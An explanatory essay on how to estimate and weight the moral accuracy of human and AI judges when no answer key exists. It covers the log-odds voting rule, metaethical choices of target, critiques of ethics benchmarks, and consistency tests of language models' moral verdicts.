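# Estimating human and AI moral reliability without an answer key

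## Why weighting moral judges requires accuracies that nobody can check

Moral reliability is how often a judge, meaning any person or AI model that gives a verdict on a moral question, gets such questions right. It matters in practice when several judges answer the same question and somebody has to combine their verdicts into a single decision. Ethics committees have long done this with people's verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) describes a growing use of language models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions on their own. If some judges are right more often than others, it seems sensible to give the more accurate judges' votes more weight, and for a simple kind of question an exact rule determines how much more. But the rule requires each judge's accuracy, and for moral questions nobody has an answer key, or list of correct answers, from which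 to calculate it.

Take a panel of one AI and three people. They must give a joint verdict on whether a doctor may withhold a terminal diagnosis from a patient because the family asks for it. The AI answers "permissible" and all three people answer "impermissible". On a head count the people win, three to one. But a head count ignores accuracy, which is the share of questions on which a judge's verdict matches the target, and the target is whatever standard a verdict must match to count as correct. (It could be a moral fact, or what a community would hold after reflection; the arithmetic is the same.)

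### The log-odds rule

Suppose the question has two possible answers, both equally likely before anyone votes, and suppose the judges err independently of one another. Then the way to be right as often as possible is to multiply each judge's vote by

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The side with the larger total wins. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right, so a judge who is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1. A judge who does no better than a coin has odds of 1 to 1 and a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight turns negative, and a vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

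The rule is well established. Nitzan and Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm whose three department heads share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. Shapley and Grofman stated the rule for voters in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Machine learning researchers still use it to combine expert models, for instance in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025).

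For the panel, the weights come out like this:

| Judge | Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.7 | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Second person | 0.7 | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Third person | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| The AI, if its accuracy is 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| The AI, if its accuracy is 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The three people have a combined weight of 2.10. An AI with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, so it overrules them even when all three disagree with it. If the AI's accuracy is 0.8, its weight falls to 1.39 and the three people outvote it.

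The logarithms come from multiplying probabilities. If withholding the diagnosis is permissible, the AI is right and the three people are wrong. With an AI accuracy of 0.9, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.0324. If it is impermissible, the AI is wrong and the people are right, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.0294. The first number is slightly larger, so "permissible" is the better bet, with a probability of about 52%. If the AI's accuracy is 0.8 instead, "impermissible" has a probability of 67%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each judge's contribution becomes a weight.

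If the AI's entered accuracy is above about 0.891, it decides every question because its weight exceeds the three people's combined. Just below that threshold, it needs at least one person to agree with it. If somebody enters 0.9 for an AI whose real accuracy is 0.6, the panel will be right 60% of the time, whereas the three people would have been right 74% of the time by simple majority without the AI.

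Weighting votes by accuracy helps when the accuracies are correct. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the two best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. So weaker judges can improve a panel's accuracy, which is a reason to keep people on it even when an AI is more accurate than any of them.

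Small changes in the judges' accuracies can also change which voting rule is best. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best rule is to let the third decide alone. If the weakest person's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the best rule becomes a majority vote with equal weights.

One of the rule's two background assumptions is that the answers are equally likely to be correct. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) treats this assumption as harmless because one can easily estimate from data how often each answer is correct. That is true when the data include the correct answers. For moral questions, it would require knowing what share of the acts put before the panel are impermissible, which again takes an answer key. The share can change the panel's verdict. If 60% of the acts are impermissible,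 the "impermissible" side starts with a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the three people now outweigh the AI with accuracy 0.9 by 2.51 to 2.20.

The independence assumption, more exactly conditional independence, is that once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's error does not make another's more likely. Keeping the judges apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who vote in secret may still share evidence, concepts and methods, and anything they share can lead them to the same mistake. If two judges always vote alike, the second adds no information, and a rule that counts both their weights counts one opinion twice.

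### Accuracy, repeatability and two kinds of error

A judge's repeatability, meaning whether it gives the same verdict when asked the same question again, is easy to measure without an answer key. Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from accuracy. The field's standard vocabulary, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), ties accuracy to closeness to a true value. Its entry on repeatability conditions mentions no true value, and requires repeats close together in time with the same procedure, operators, system and conditions. For an AI, the nearest equivalent would be the same model, with the same settings and the same wording of the question.

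A judge who answers "impermissible" to every question is 100% repeatable, but its accuracy is just the share of questions for which "impermissible" is the right answer. On a set where half the acts are wrong, its accuracy is 50%, and the rule correctly gives it a weight of zero. If 80% of the acts are wrong, the same judge has an accuracy of 0.8 and gets a weight of 1.39, as much as the better-informed AI in the table, even though its verdicts carry no information about the act being judged. Noticing the problem would require knowing whether the set was balanced or made up mostly of wrong acts.

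Even when judges' verdicts vary, an accurate judge and an inaccurate one can have the same repeatability. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of giving the right verdict each time it is asked a certain question. Two separate verdicts will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the chance of a right verdict is only 10%, the sum is the same, so the verdicts still agree 82% of the time. Low repeatability does set an upper limit on how accurate a judge can be. A judge whose verdicts agree with each other only 82% of the time can't be more than about 90% accurate, because whenever two of its verdicts on the same question conflict, at least one must be wrong.

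This depends on the distinction between random and systematic error. JCGM defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next. Systematic error, or bias, is what would remain after averaging over endless repeats, and JCGM's entry on measurement trueness links it to the gap between the long-run average and the reference value. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. One team shows bias, because its shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, perhaps due to a bent gunsight. Another shows noise, because its shots scatter widely around the centre. If the targets are turned over so that the bull's-eye is hidden, anyone can still see which teams scatter, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is on the centre or a foot to the left.

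People who weigh moral verdicts can see how much judges disagree, but not which judges are right. Disagreement alone can still show that a judge is unreliable. In one example from Kahneman and colleagues, asylum cases were allotted at random to different judges, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. Because the allotment was random, the two faced roughly the same share of deserving applicants, whatever that share was. Their admission rates differ by 83 percentage points, so their error rates must add up to at least 83%, and at least one of them must have been wrong in more than 40% of cases. We can conclude this without knowing the right answer to a single case, but we can't tell which judge was less accurate, and we would need to know that to weight their verdicts.

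Repeating a question doesn't remove bias either. An operator can ask an AI the same question 25 times and take the majority verdict. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if the AI has a 70% chance of being right on each try, but wrong about 98% of the time if that chance is 30%. In both cases the majority verdict will almost always be the same, so the AI will look consistent.

### Where the count would come from

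In some fields, events reveal the correct answers. If a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain tomorrow, a year gives 365 forecasts and 365 answers, and if 292 of them match, the accuracy is 0.80. Berend and Kontorovich assume that judges of unknown accuracy can be tested the same way, by querying a judge m times, counting the k correct answers, and estimating the accuracy p as k/m. An AI moral judge can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so m can be large, but k can't be counted without knowing which answers are correct. If a doctor withholds a diagnosis, the patient may find out and be furious, or die in peace. Whether those consequences made it wrong to withhold the diagnosis is another moral question, and the judges may disagree about that too.

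Shapley and Grofman anticipated the complaint that a voter's competence "is not well defined and may be impossible to operationalize", and they gave three replies. First, one can keep a track record for exams, or for predictions of whether gold will rise or fall the next day. That works in those cases, but not for moral questions without an answer key. Second, where no correct choice may exist, they suggest treating as correct whatever the majority of an infinitely large voting population would choose. This makes accuracy measurable, but only as skill at matching majority opinion, so someone who opposed slavery in a society that favoured it would score badly. Third, they suggest letting the voters rate one another and combining the ratings step by step until they settle. This measures what they call "perceived relative competence", so a panel of people who distrust machines, or who are in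 awe of them, would pass that attitude into the weights.

Tests of AI models have a similar problem. According to Snoswell and colleagues, existing evaluations mainly check whether models can match human judgments. Such a score cannot settle whether an AI should overrule three people, because if the majority verdict of human raters serves as the key, the majority is right by definition, and an AI that judged better than the majority would lose marks for disagreeing. Using another AI model as the marker doesn't solve this. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) object in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that doing so assumes the marker already has the ability being tested. According to a report from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a *Nature* paper by one of its researchers and co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere concludes that current methods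 fall short of proving moral competence in AI models.

Imposing weights that rest on doubtful numbers may also be unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are more competent political judges than others, but rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those excluded could rightly object. He was writing about citizens, but the three people on the panel could make much the same objection. At an AI accuracy of 0.9 their votes never change the result, and the only justification for this is an accuracy figure that nobody has measured.

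Four kinds of evidence might replace the missing count of correct verdicts, but each yields an estimate of accuracy only with a further assumption about how verdicts relate to the target. The most direct is consistency. A researcher changes a detail that should make no moral difference and checks whether the verdict stays the same, as Kilov and colleagues did with 1,000 generated cases. When many judges answer many questions, a latent-class model, which treats the correct answer as an unseen category, can infer each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Judges can also predict how others will answer, and the surprisingly popular method then favours the answer that is more common than they predicted. Finally, a reference panel of experts can think the questions through, and their verdicts can replace the key.

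## Deciding what a correct moral answer would be

On a Friday, a patient asks her doctor whether her cancer has come back. The scan shows that it has, but her son is getting married the next day, so the doctor tells her the results haven't arrived and plans to tell her the truth on Monday. On a review panel, an AI model judges the lie impermissible and a nurse judges it permissible. Which of them is accurate depends on what would make a moral answer correct. Philosophers disagree about that, and some think nothing would, so anyone estimating accuracy has to choose a standard of correctness and state it.

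### Four candidates for the target

Moral realists think that the doctor's lie is either wrong or not, whatever anyone believes about it. Singh defines the view by three claims: moral statements are true or false, some of them are true, and their truth doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes or opinions. People's behaviour counts in favour of realism. *Moral Realism* (2014) notes that people push themselves to face death when they think it is their duty. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out that people who think abortion is wrong try to get it banned for everybody. Nobody does that over a matter of taste. Realism also explains how a lone dissenter can be right when everyone else is wrong.

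If realists are right, accuracy has a clear meaning for every judge, even for humanity as a whole, but we have nowhere to look up the answers. Even a very large survey would only show what people think. Testers can still catch some errors by looking for judges who contradict themselves. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay, 2007) covers naturalists, the realists who take moral facts to be part of the natural world. Naturalists might hope to find some of the answers by measurement. If wrongness were the same thing as causing avoidable suffering, for example, a researcher could try to measure the suffering that a lie causes. But other philosophers would reject that definition of wrongness, and measuring suffering would not settle their disagreement.

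A less demanding target is the verdict that a well-placed person would reach. In one version, that person is an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts, favours nobody and reasons without mistakes. In another, it is someone who has reached reflective equilibrium by going back and forth between general principles and particular verdicts, revising each until they fit. This target helps explain why we discount verdicts that people give in ignorance, in haste or out of self-interest, and it doesn't require moral facts that exist apart from all minds. People can still get the answer wrong. As McGrath pointed out about constructivism, a family of views on which the correct moral answer is whatever the right procedure produces, some people will be better than others at carrying out the procedure.

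An experimenter can only approximate an ideal observer's verdicts, by asking people to reflect. She could record a judge's verdicts on 100 questions, give a group of people the facts, the opposing arguments and several weeks to reflect, and count how many of the judge's verdicts match the group's considered verdicts. (A later section covers using experts for this.) People may never finish reflecting, though, and two careful people who start from different convictions may settle on different answers. The nurse's verdict could then be accurate by her own equilibrium and inaccurate by someone else's.

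The target could instead be what a given community believes. Someone who thinks morality is a set of social conventions will consider this the only target. It also has a practical justification, because a hospital's ethics committee answers to the people it serves, and they may reasonably expect it to apply their standards rather than a philosopher's. A community's beliefs are also easy to measure. A random sample of 1,000 people gives the share who accept the lie to within about three percentage points.

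The hard part is choosing the community. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, took a Gallup poll from that year as a reason to lean cautiously towards tolerance of homosexuality, if every American's view counts equally. But Sherman also thought it safe to say that a significant majority of the world's people opposed gay marriage. A judge who defended gay marriage could therefore have lost marks just because the tester counted the whole world's views instead of one country's. Majorities can also be unjust. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give the example of prejudice against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A tester can ask what the community would believe after informed discussion, but then has to decide how much discussion is enough.

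The remaining possibility is that no moral verdict is true. Expressivists think that someone who calls the lie wrong is expressing an attitude or a plan rather than a belief that could be true or false. Their best evidence is that people who make a moral judgment are usually motivated to act on it. If someone says she ought to give to charity but feels no pull at all to give, she seems not to believe what she says, whereas someone can believe it's raining and do nothing about it. Error theorists think that moral statements do express beliefs, but that these beliefs are never true because there are no moral facts for them to describe.

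Error theorists hold that every judge has an accuracy of zero, and simple expressivists hold that there is nothing to score. McGrath notes that many modern anti-realists try hard to recover talk of moral truth, so some of them might accept a version of scoring. Even without moral truth, attitudes can be more or less coherent. If the AI condemns the doctor's lie but excuses the same lie from a surgeon, a tester can count that as a fault without deciding whether the lie was wrong. But weighting judges by this count would reward coherence, so a judge with consistently terrible attitudes would get a high weight.

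For the doctor's lie, suppose that 62% of people in the hospital's town call it permissible, and that after a day of discussion only 45% still do. The AI's and the nurse's verdicts then score as follows:

| Target | The AI: "impermissible" | The nurse: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| A mind-independent moral fact | Right or wrong, but nobody can look it up | The opposite of the AI's score, also unknown |
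| The nurse's own view after long reflection | Unknown until she has reflected | Unknown until she has reflected |
| What most of the town holds today | Wrong | Right |
| What most of the town holds after discussion | Right | Wrong |
| No truth, only attitudes | No score; testers can check it against the AI's other verdicts | No score; testers can check it against the nurse's other verdicts |

The same thing can happen across a whole set of questions. If an AI's verdicts on 100 questions match the town's present opinion on 70 and its considered opinion on 85, those same verdicts give the AI a log-odds weight of 0.85 when the target is present opinion and 1.73 when it is considered opinion.

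### Why a moral expert is harder to identify than a forecaster

McGrath argued in 2008 that, on contested questions, we can't find the best judges first and then take the correct answers from them, even if some judges are more accurate than others. Her argument, as Cosker-Rowland (2019) sets it out in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, starts from an everyday disagreement. You think a train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and Alice thinks it leaves at half past. Unless you have a reason, apart from the dispute itself, to think Alice is the one who is mistaken, you don't know when the train leaves. McGrath thinks we are in the same position about the death penalty, abortion and eating meat.

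She allows two ways out. One is a wide consensus on your side, which contested questions lack. The other is the support of experts, but to identify them we would need an "independent check", meaning one that isn't itself in serious dispute. We can check weather forecasters this way because everyone can see whether it rained, and people who know nothing about making shoes can tell which cobbler's shoes last. But to decide whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is more reliable than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, we have to rely on our own moral judgment, which is what we wanted the expert to help with.

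Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem. The people who could check a moral expert's answers are those who least need the expert. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one by watching who gets lost, but, as Pierson remarked to McGrath, someone with terrible moral judgment will tend to trust advisers who share it.

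Qualifications don't solve the problem. Singer proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replied that philosophy professors meet all these conditions and still disagree with one another. Their disagreement limits their average accuracy. If 70% of a group answers yes to a question and 30% answers no, at most 70% of them are right, whichever answer is correct. When a group splits evenly, its average accuracy is exactly 50%, although one member might be right every time. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, we would have to settle which theory that is before we could check an expert, and people have long disagreed about that.

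In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argued that doubts about moral expertise pose a problem for realists. If there are moral facts, some people should be better placed to find them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a physicist. Yet it sounds odd when a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat gives it up and explains that his wife told him it was immoral. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers realists a possible reply. Deferring to an equal is suspicious on any subject, and that may be the only reason moral deference seems odd. McGrath defends a different explanation in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, that a person who merely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If she is correct, people could have good reason not to simply obey an AI even after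 somebody had proved it accurate.

The philosophers Jason Decker and Daniel Groll think that McGrath asks too much of an independent check. Some pastors believe that the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. They don't accept the fossil record as a check, so by McGrath's standard nobody could identify geologists as the experts on the earth's age, which is absurd. Cosker-Rowland defends McGrath by adding another way to break a tie. When two theories explain the same evidence, the one that assumes fewer new kinds of thing is better, and planted fossils require a supernatural planter. Believers in a young earth generally accept that principle too. The principle won't help much in the case of the doctor's lie, because the AI and the nurse don't disagree about what kinds of thing exist.

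Decker and Groll's other example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors and may switch after the host opens another. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching improves the odds, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to tell her she was wrong. The argument died down after about 1,000 school experiments showed that she was right. Decker and Groll argue that she knew the answer before the experiments. That seems true, but other people could be sure that she knew only because somebody could play the game and count the wins, and there is no equivalent test for the doctor's lie.

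The more useful replies look for partial evidence of whose judgment is reliable. Sherman shows that McGrath accepted some such evidence after another philosopher pressed her. She granted that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', since money from the slave trade was likely to distort the opponents' views. We know from other subjects that financial interest biases people, so we can suspect bias here without knowing the moral answer. We can likewise doubt judges who rely on false information. Such evidence can justify giving a judge less weight, but it doesn't establish how much less, and a judge with no known bias may still be wrong.

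McGrath also suggests using a personal track record. If you and I have often disagreed, and after reflection I have usually come round to your view, I have some reason to think you are right about our current disagreements. We could keep count, and if I adopted your view in 28 of 40 disagreements and you adopted mine in 4, the record would favour you. But I might have come round because you argue better or because I like you, so the count is good evidence only if the arguments that changed my mind would also have survived someone else's scrutiny.

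The history of moral views provides a longer record. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham was early to take animal suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill, also a utilitarian, was an early supporter of women's rights. When Pierson asked whether this suggests that utilitarians are moral experts, McGrath agreed that it counts in their favour but said that their record would have to be compared with those of Kantians and others. A fair comparison would also have to include views utilitarians held that later generations rejected. Such a comparison uses present-day opinion as the answer key, which will seem reasonable for slavery but less so for questions we still argue about.

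McGrath thinks morals differ from weather only in degree, because moral mistakes can have visible results. Unrest is evidence that a society is unjust, though weak evidence, since a just reform can also bring people onto the streets. So the credentials problem doesn't make all judges equal, but it does mean that nobody can work out from a judge's record whether the judge is right 80% or 90% of the time. That difference decided who won the vote in the panel of one AI and three people.

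### What ethics benchmarks measure

AI developers often measure progress with benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a rule for scoring answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI is. To score a verdict as correct, a tester needs a ground truth to compare it with. Researchers who claim to score ethics therefore assume that there are moral facts and that we have access to them, and they rarely argue for either assumption.

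Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Suppose a carmaker trains its system to match the players' answers and then advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. The system's score measures how closely it agrees with the players. That shows how ethical the system is only to the extent that the players' answers match the moral facts, if there are any.

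Suppose the majority answer in a survey is correct on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A judge who agrees with the majority on 90% of the questions could be anywhere from 70% accurate, if the majority is right every time they disagree, to 90% accurate, if the majority is wrong every time they disagree. A judge who agrees with the majority on only 80% of the questions could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate. The judge who agrees less often may therefore be the more accurate one, and nobody can check the assumption that the majority is right 80% of the time.

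LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if there are no moral facts, the data in a moral benchmark can only be about preferences or conventions, and a high score shows agreement with those. They consider the objection that a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although unicorns don't exist, so a moral benchmark may not need moral facts either. They answer that pictures of unicorns do exist and people agree on what a unicorn looks like.

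Most of this is convincing, but the conclusion that ethics benchmarks are impossible goes too far. Taking reflective equilibrium as the target also gives correct and incorrect answers to score against. LaCroix and Luccioni grant that it may be possible to benchmark social conventions, but they reject calling the result a measure of ethics and leaving the target unstated. That criticism applies widely, because 52 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed compare a model's judgments with a reference standard, which might be crowd workers' answers in one paper and experts' in another.

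Talat and colleagues object to machine moral verdicts more generally. They examined Delphi, a 2021 model trained on crowd workers' answers to return a moral judgment on whatever situation a user typed in. They think it is a mistake to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which the average of a crowd's guesses can closely match because the ox has a weight that can be measured. Societies change their moral views through argument and dissent, as they did over slavery, and a machine that returns the average view leaves no room for either. Talat and colleagues call such systems unsafe at any accuracy, partly because nobody is accountable for the verdicts.

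Much of this is an objection to acting on a machine's verdicts, and a person could accept it while still wanting to know how often the machine is right. But it does create a measurement problem for anyone whose target is community opinion, because that opinion changes over time and the machine may influence it. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, warns that if people start deferring to AI on moral questions, their answers will drift towards the AI's, and its scores will rise even if it hasn't improved. Chess players can safely learn from engines because wins and losses still show which engine is stronger. Prewitt concludes that no test of an AI's value judgments is worth taking seriously. That is too pessimistic for a test of agreement with a stated community, provided that the testers collect people's answers before they have seen the AI's.

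### Choosing the questions

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so it depends on which questions the tester asks. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of all morally significant situations would look like. The samples in use are uneven. Of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, only 20% use cases from real life, while 54% use artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Dataset sizes also differ, with 8 medical vignettes in one and over 97,000 trolley variants in another.

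The mix can reverse a ranking. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones, and the nurse on 90% and 70%:

| Question set | AI's accuracy (weight) | Nurse's accuracy (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% clear, 20% contested | 90.4% (2.24) | 86.0% (1.82) |
| 20% clear, 80% contested | 67.6% (0.74) | 74.0% (1.05) |

Clear moral cases are easier to test with because people agree on the answers. ETHICS, a widely used dataset, consists of scenarios that its creators consider clear-cut. But people seldom convene a panel for such cases, and weights estimated from them would favour the AI on contested questions, where it is the weaker judge.

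A hospital can avoid part of the problem by drawing its test questions at random from the cases its own committee has handled, since it doesn't need a sample of all possible moral situations. The test will still miss some rare cases. If one case in 500 involves some unusual feature, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. LaCroix and Luccioni call this the long-tail problem and think it would make ethics benchmarks fail even if moral realism were true. It limits every kind of benchmark, but missing a case is more serious in a hospital, where it may harm somebody, than in chess, where it loses a game.

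Some questions in existing datasets aren't moral questions. Delphi answered "It's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible medical advice. Even "should I do my homework?" can be about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require. A tester who leaves such questions in may give weight to an AI's moral judgments because it knows about allergies.

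Moral questions often contain factual ones. McGrath distinguishes deferring to someone because they know more facts from deferring because they have better moral judgment. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is trusting the historian's knowledge of what each one did. Similarly, the nurse may find the doctor's lie acceptable because she expects the patient never to find out, while the AI expects the patient to find out and lose trust in her doctors.

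To separate factual disagreements from moral ones, a tester can ask each judge what they expect to happen, then state the facts and ask for the verdict again. If the AI and the nurse now agree, their dispute was about the facts. Suppose that happens in 60 of 100 disagreements, so that only the other 40 need a moral target. For the 60, the hospital can check the judges' predictions roughly as a forecaster would, by following up similar patients to see how many learned of the lie and how they reacted.

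Test cases that state the relevant facts don't measure whether a judge would have noticed them. Snoswell and colleagues object that test cases come with the morally important features already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. A judge could be excellent at weighing a clear summary but fail to notice, in a long medical record, that somebody had lied. Context also changes people's answers. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. It makes sense to test judges both with the facts stated and with the facts left for them to find, report the two accuracies separately, and base the weights on whichever test is closer to what the panel will see.

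### Choosing the form of the answer

The log-odds rule in the previous section assumes that each question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Some questions may have no correct answer. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that philosophers design dilemmas this way to bring out a conflict between principles. If a tester requires a yes or no and treats the majority answer as correct, judges gain or lose marks on such questions even though neither answer is correct.

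Allowing "no determinate answer" as a third response can change who scores higher. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have no determinate answer. The AI answers yes or no to every question and is right on 72 of the other 80. The nurse replies "no determinate answer" to the 20, and also to 10 questions that do have an answer, and gets 65 of the remaining 70 right. If the tester drops the 20, the AI scores 90% and the nurse 81%. If the tester keeps them and counts the third response as correct there, the nurse scores 85% and the AI 72%. Judges also need a separate way to reply "I don't know", or the tester will mistake their ignorance for a claim that the question has no determinate answer.

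What makes a question indeterminate also depends on the target. If the target is a community's view, a question might be indeterminate when opinion is evenly split. A realist could think a question has an answer even though people will never agree on it.

Snoswell and colleagues propose that, for most hard questions, testers check whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range instead of looking for a single right answer, because reasonable people disagree. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed do anything like this. The approach is a sensible way to catch an AI with outrageous views, but it is less useful for deciding how much weight each vote should get. If both verdicts on the doctor's lie are acceptable, the AI and the nurse both get full marks, and there is no reason from that question to count one vote more than the other. Deciding where the acceptable range ends also requires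 a moral judgment.

Graded verdicts keep information that yes-or-no verdicts lose. If the nurse rates the lie's wrongness at 4 out of 10 and the AI rates it at 6, a cut-off at 5 gives them opposite verdicts, just as it would if they had answered 0 and 10. But a 6 could mean either that the lie is moderately wrong or that the judge is only moderately sure it is wrong at all. Testers should ask about wrongness and confidence separately, because only confidence is a probability that the log-odds rule could use. A similar confusion can affect the answer key. If 62% of the town accepts the lie, a tester who enters 62% as the degree to which the lie is acceptable has changed the target without noticing.

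## Testing whether a judge's verdicts are consistent

A tester may know that two moral questions have the same right answer without knowing what that answer is. For example, the order in which a question lists "permissible" and "impermissible" can't change whether a doctor's lie was permissible. If an AI answers "permissible" with one order and "impermissible" with the other, one of its verdicts is wrong, and the tester can count that error without an answer key.

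### From contradictions to a minimum error rate

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and looks for cases where the judge's answers violate that relation. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

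Two questions can test a judge's consistency even if their correct answers differ. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail, then asked again with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Few people would defend that pattern, even if they disagree about who should get bail. Even an excellent judge can fail a consistency test. The chess engine Leela plays far better than any human, but rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%, even though neither change affects who is winning in the positions tested.

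To turn contradictions into an error rate, suppose a tester gives a judge n pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair have the same correct answer. The judge gives different verdicts on a share f of the pairs. Each of those f × n pairs contains at least one wrong verdict, and the judge has given 2n verdicts in total, so

average error ≥ (f × n) / 2n = f / 2

A judge that reverses its verdict on 14% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 7% of the time. If each question has only two possible answers, each reversed pair contains exactly one error and every other pair contains either none or two, so the error rate also can't exceed 1 − f/2, where f is the fraction of pairs reversed. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 7% to 93% with 14% reversals, and anywhere from 0% to 100% with none.

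The judge could deserve a log-odds weight of at most 2.59, which corresponds to an accuracy of 93%. On the panel of one AI and three people, the AI needs an accuracy above 89.1% to overrule all three people. An AI that reverses more than 21.8% of its verdicts can't have an average accuracy that high. But this limit is on average accuracy across both versions of the questions. The AI might be right every time on the original wording and make all its mistakes on the reworded version, so the limit applies to the panel only if its cases have a similar mix of wordings.

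A judge who always answers "impermissible" passes every test of this kind. The tester can catch this judge by adding pairs of cases whose correct answers must be opposite, such as taking a neighbour's bicycle with her permission and taking it without. A judge who gets everything wrong would still pass, because reversing all of a perfect judge's yes-or-no verdicts doesn't change which ones match. The bail test could catch the judge who is always wrong, but only because it assumes that a worse record never strengthens the case for bail. That assumption is a moral claim, though an easy one to accept.

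### Repetition, rewording and point of view

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran several of these tests on the same material in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. An AI model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) made 129,156 judgments of the results. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

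They began with plain repetition. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict became the baseline. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of posts, and DeepSeek on 87%. The researchers then compared the baseline with the verdicts on the rewritten posts. On a smaller sample, they left the posts alone and changed the instructions to the model:

| What changed | Verdicts that changed | Minimum average error |
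|---|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% | None, because the remark may be relevant |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| The model explains before giving a verdict | 22.8% | 11.4% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| No instructions, so the model answers freely | 55.0% | 27.5%, if the verdicts were classified correctly |

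Trivial edits changed about as many verdicts as judging the same post again would, so the models seem to handle those edits well. Retelling the story in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", had a much larger effect, changing 27.3% of verdicts. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the changes altered whether the model blamed the narrator at all.

The persuasive remarks sometimes backfired. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her anxiety. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

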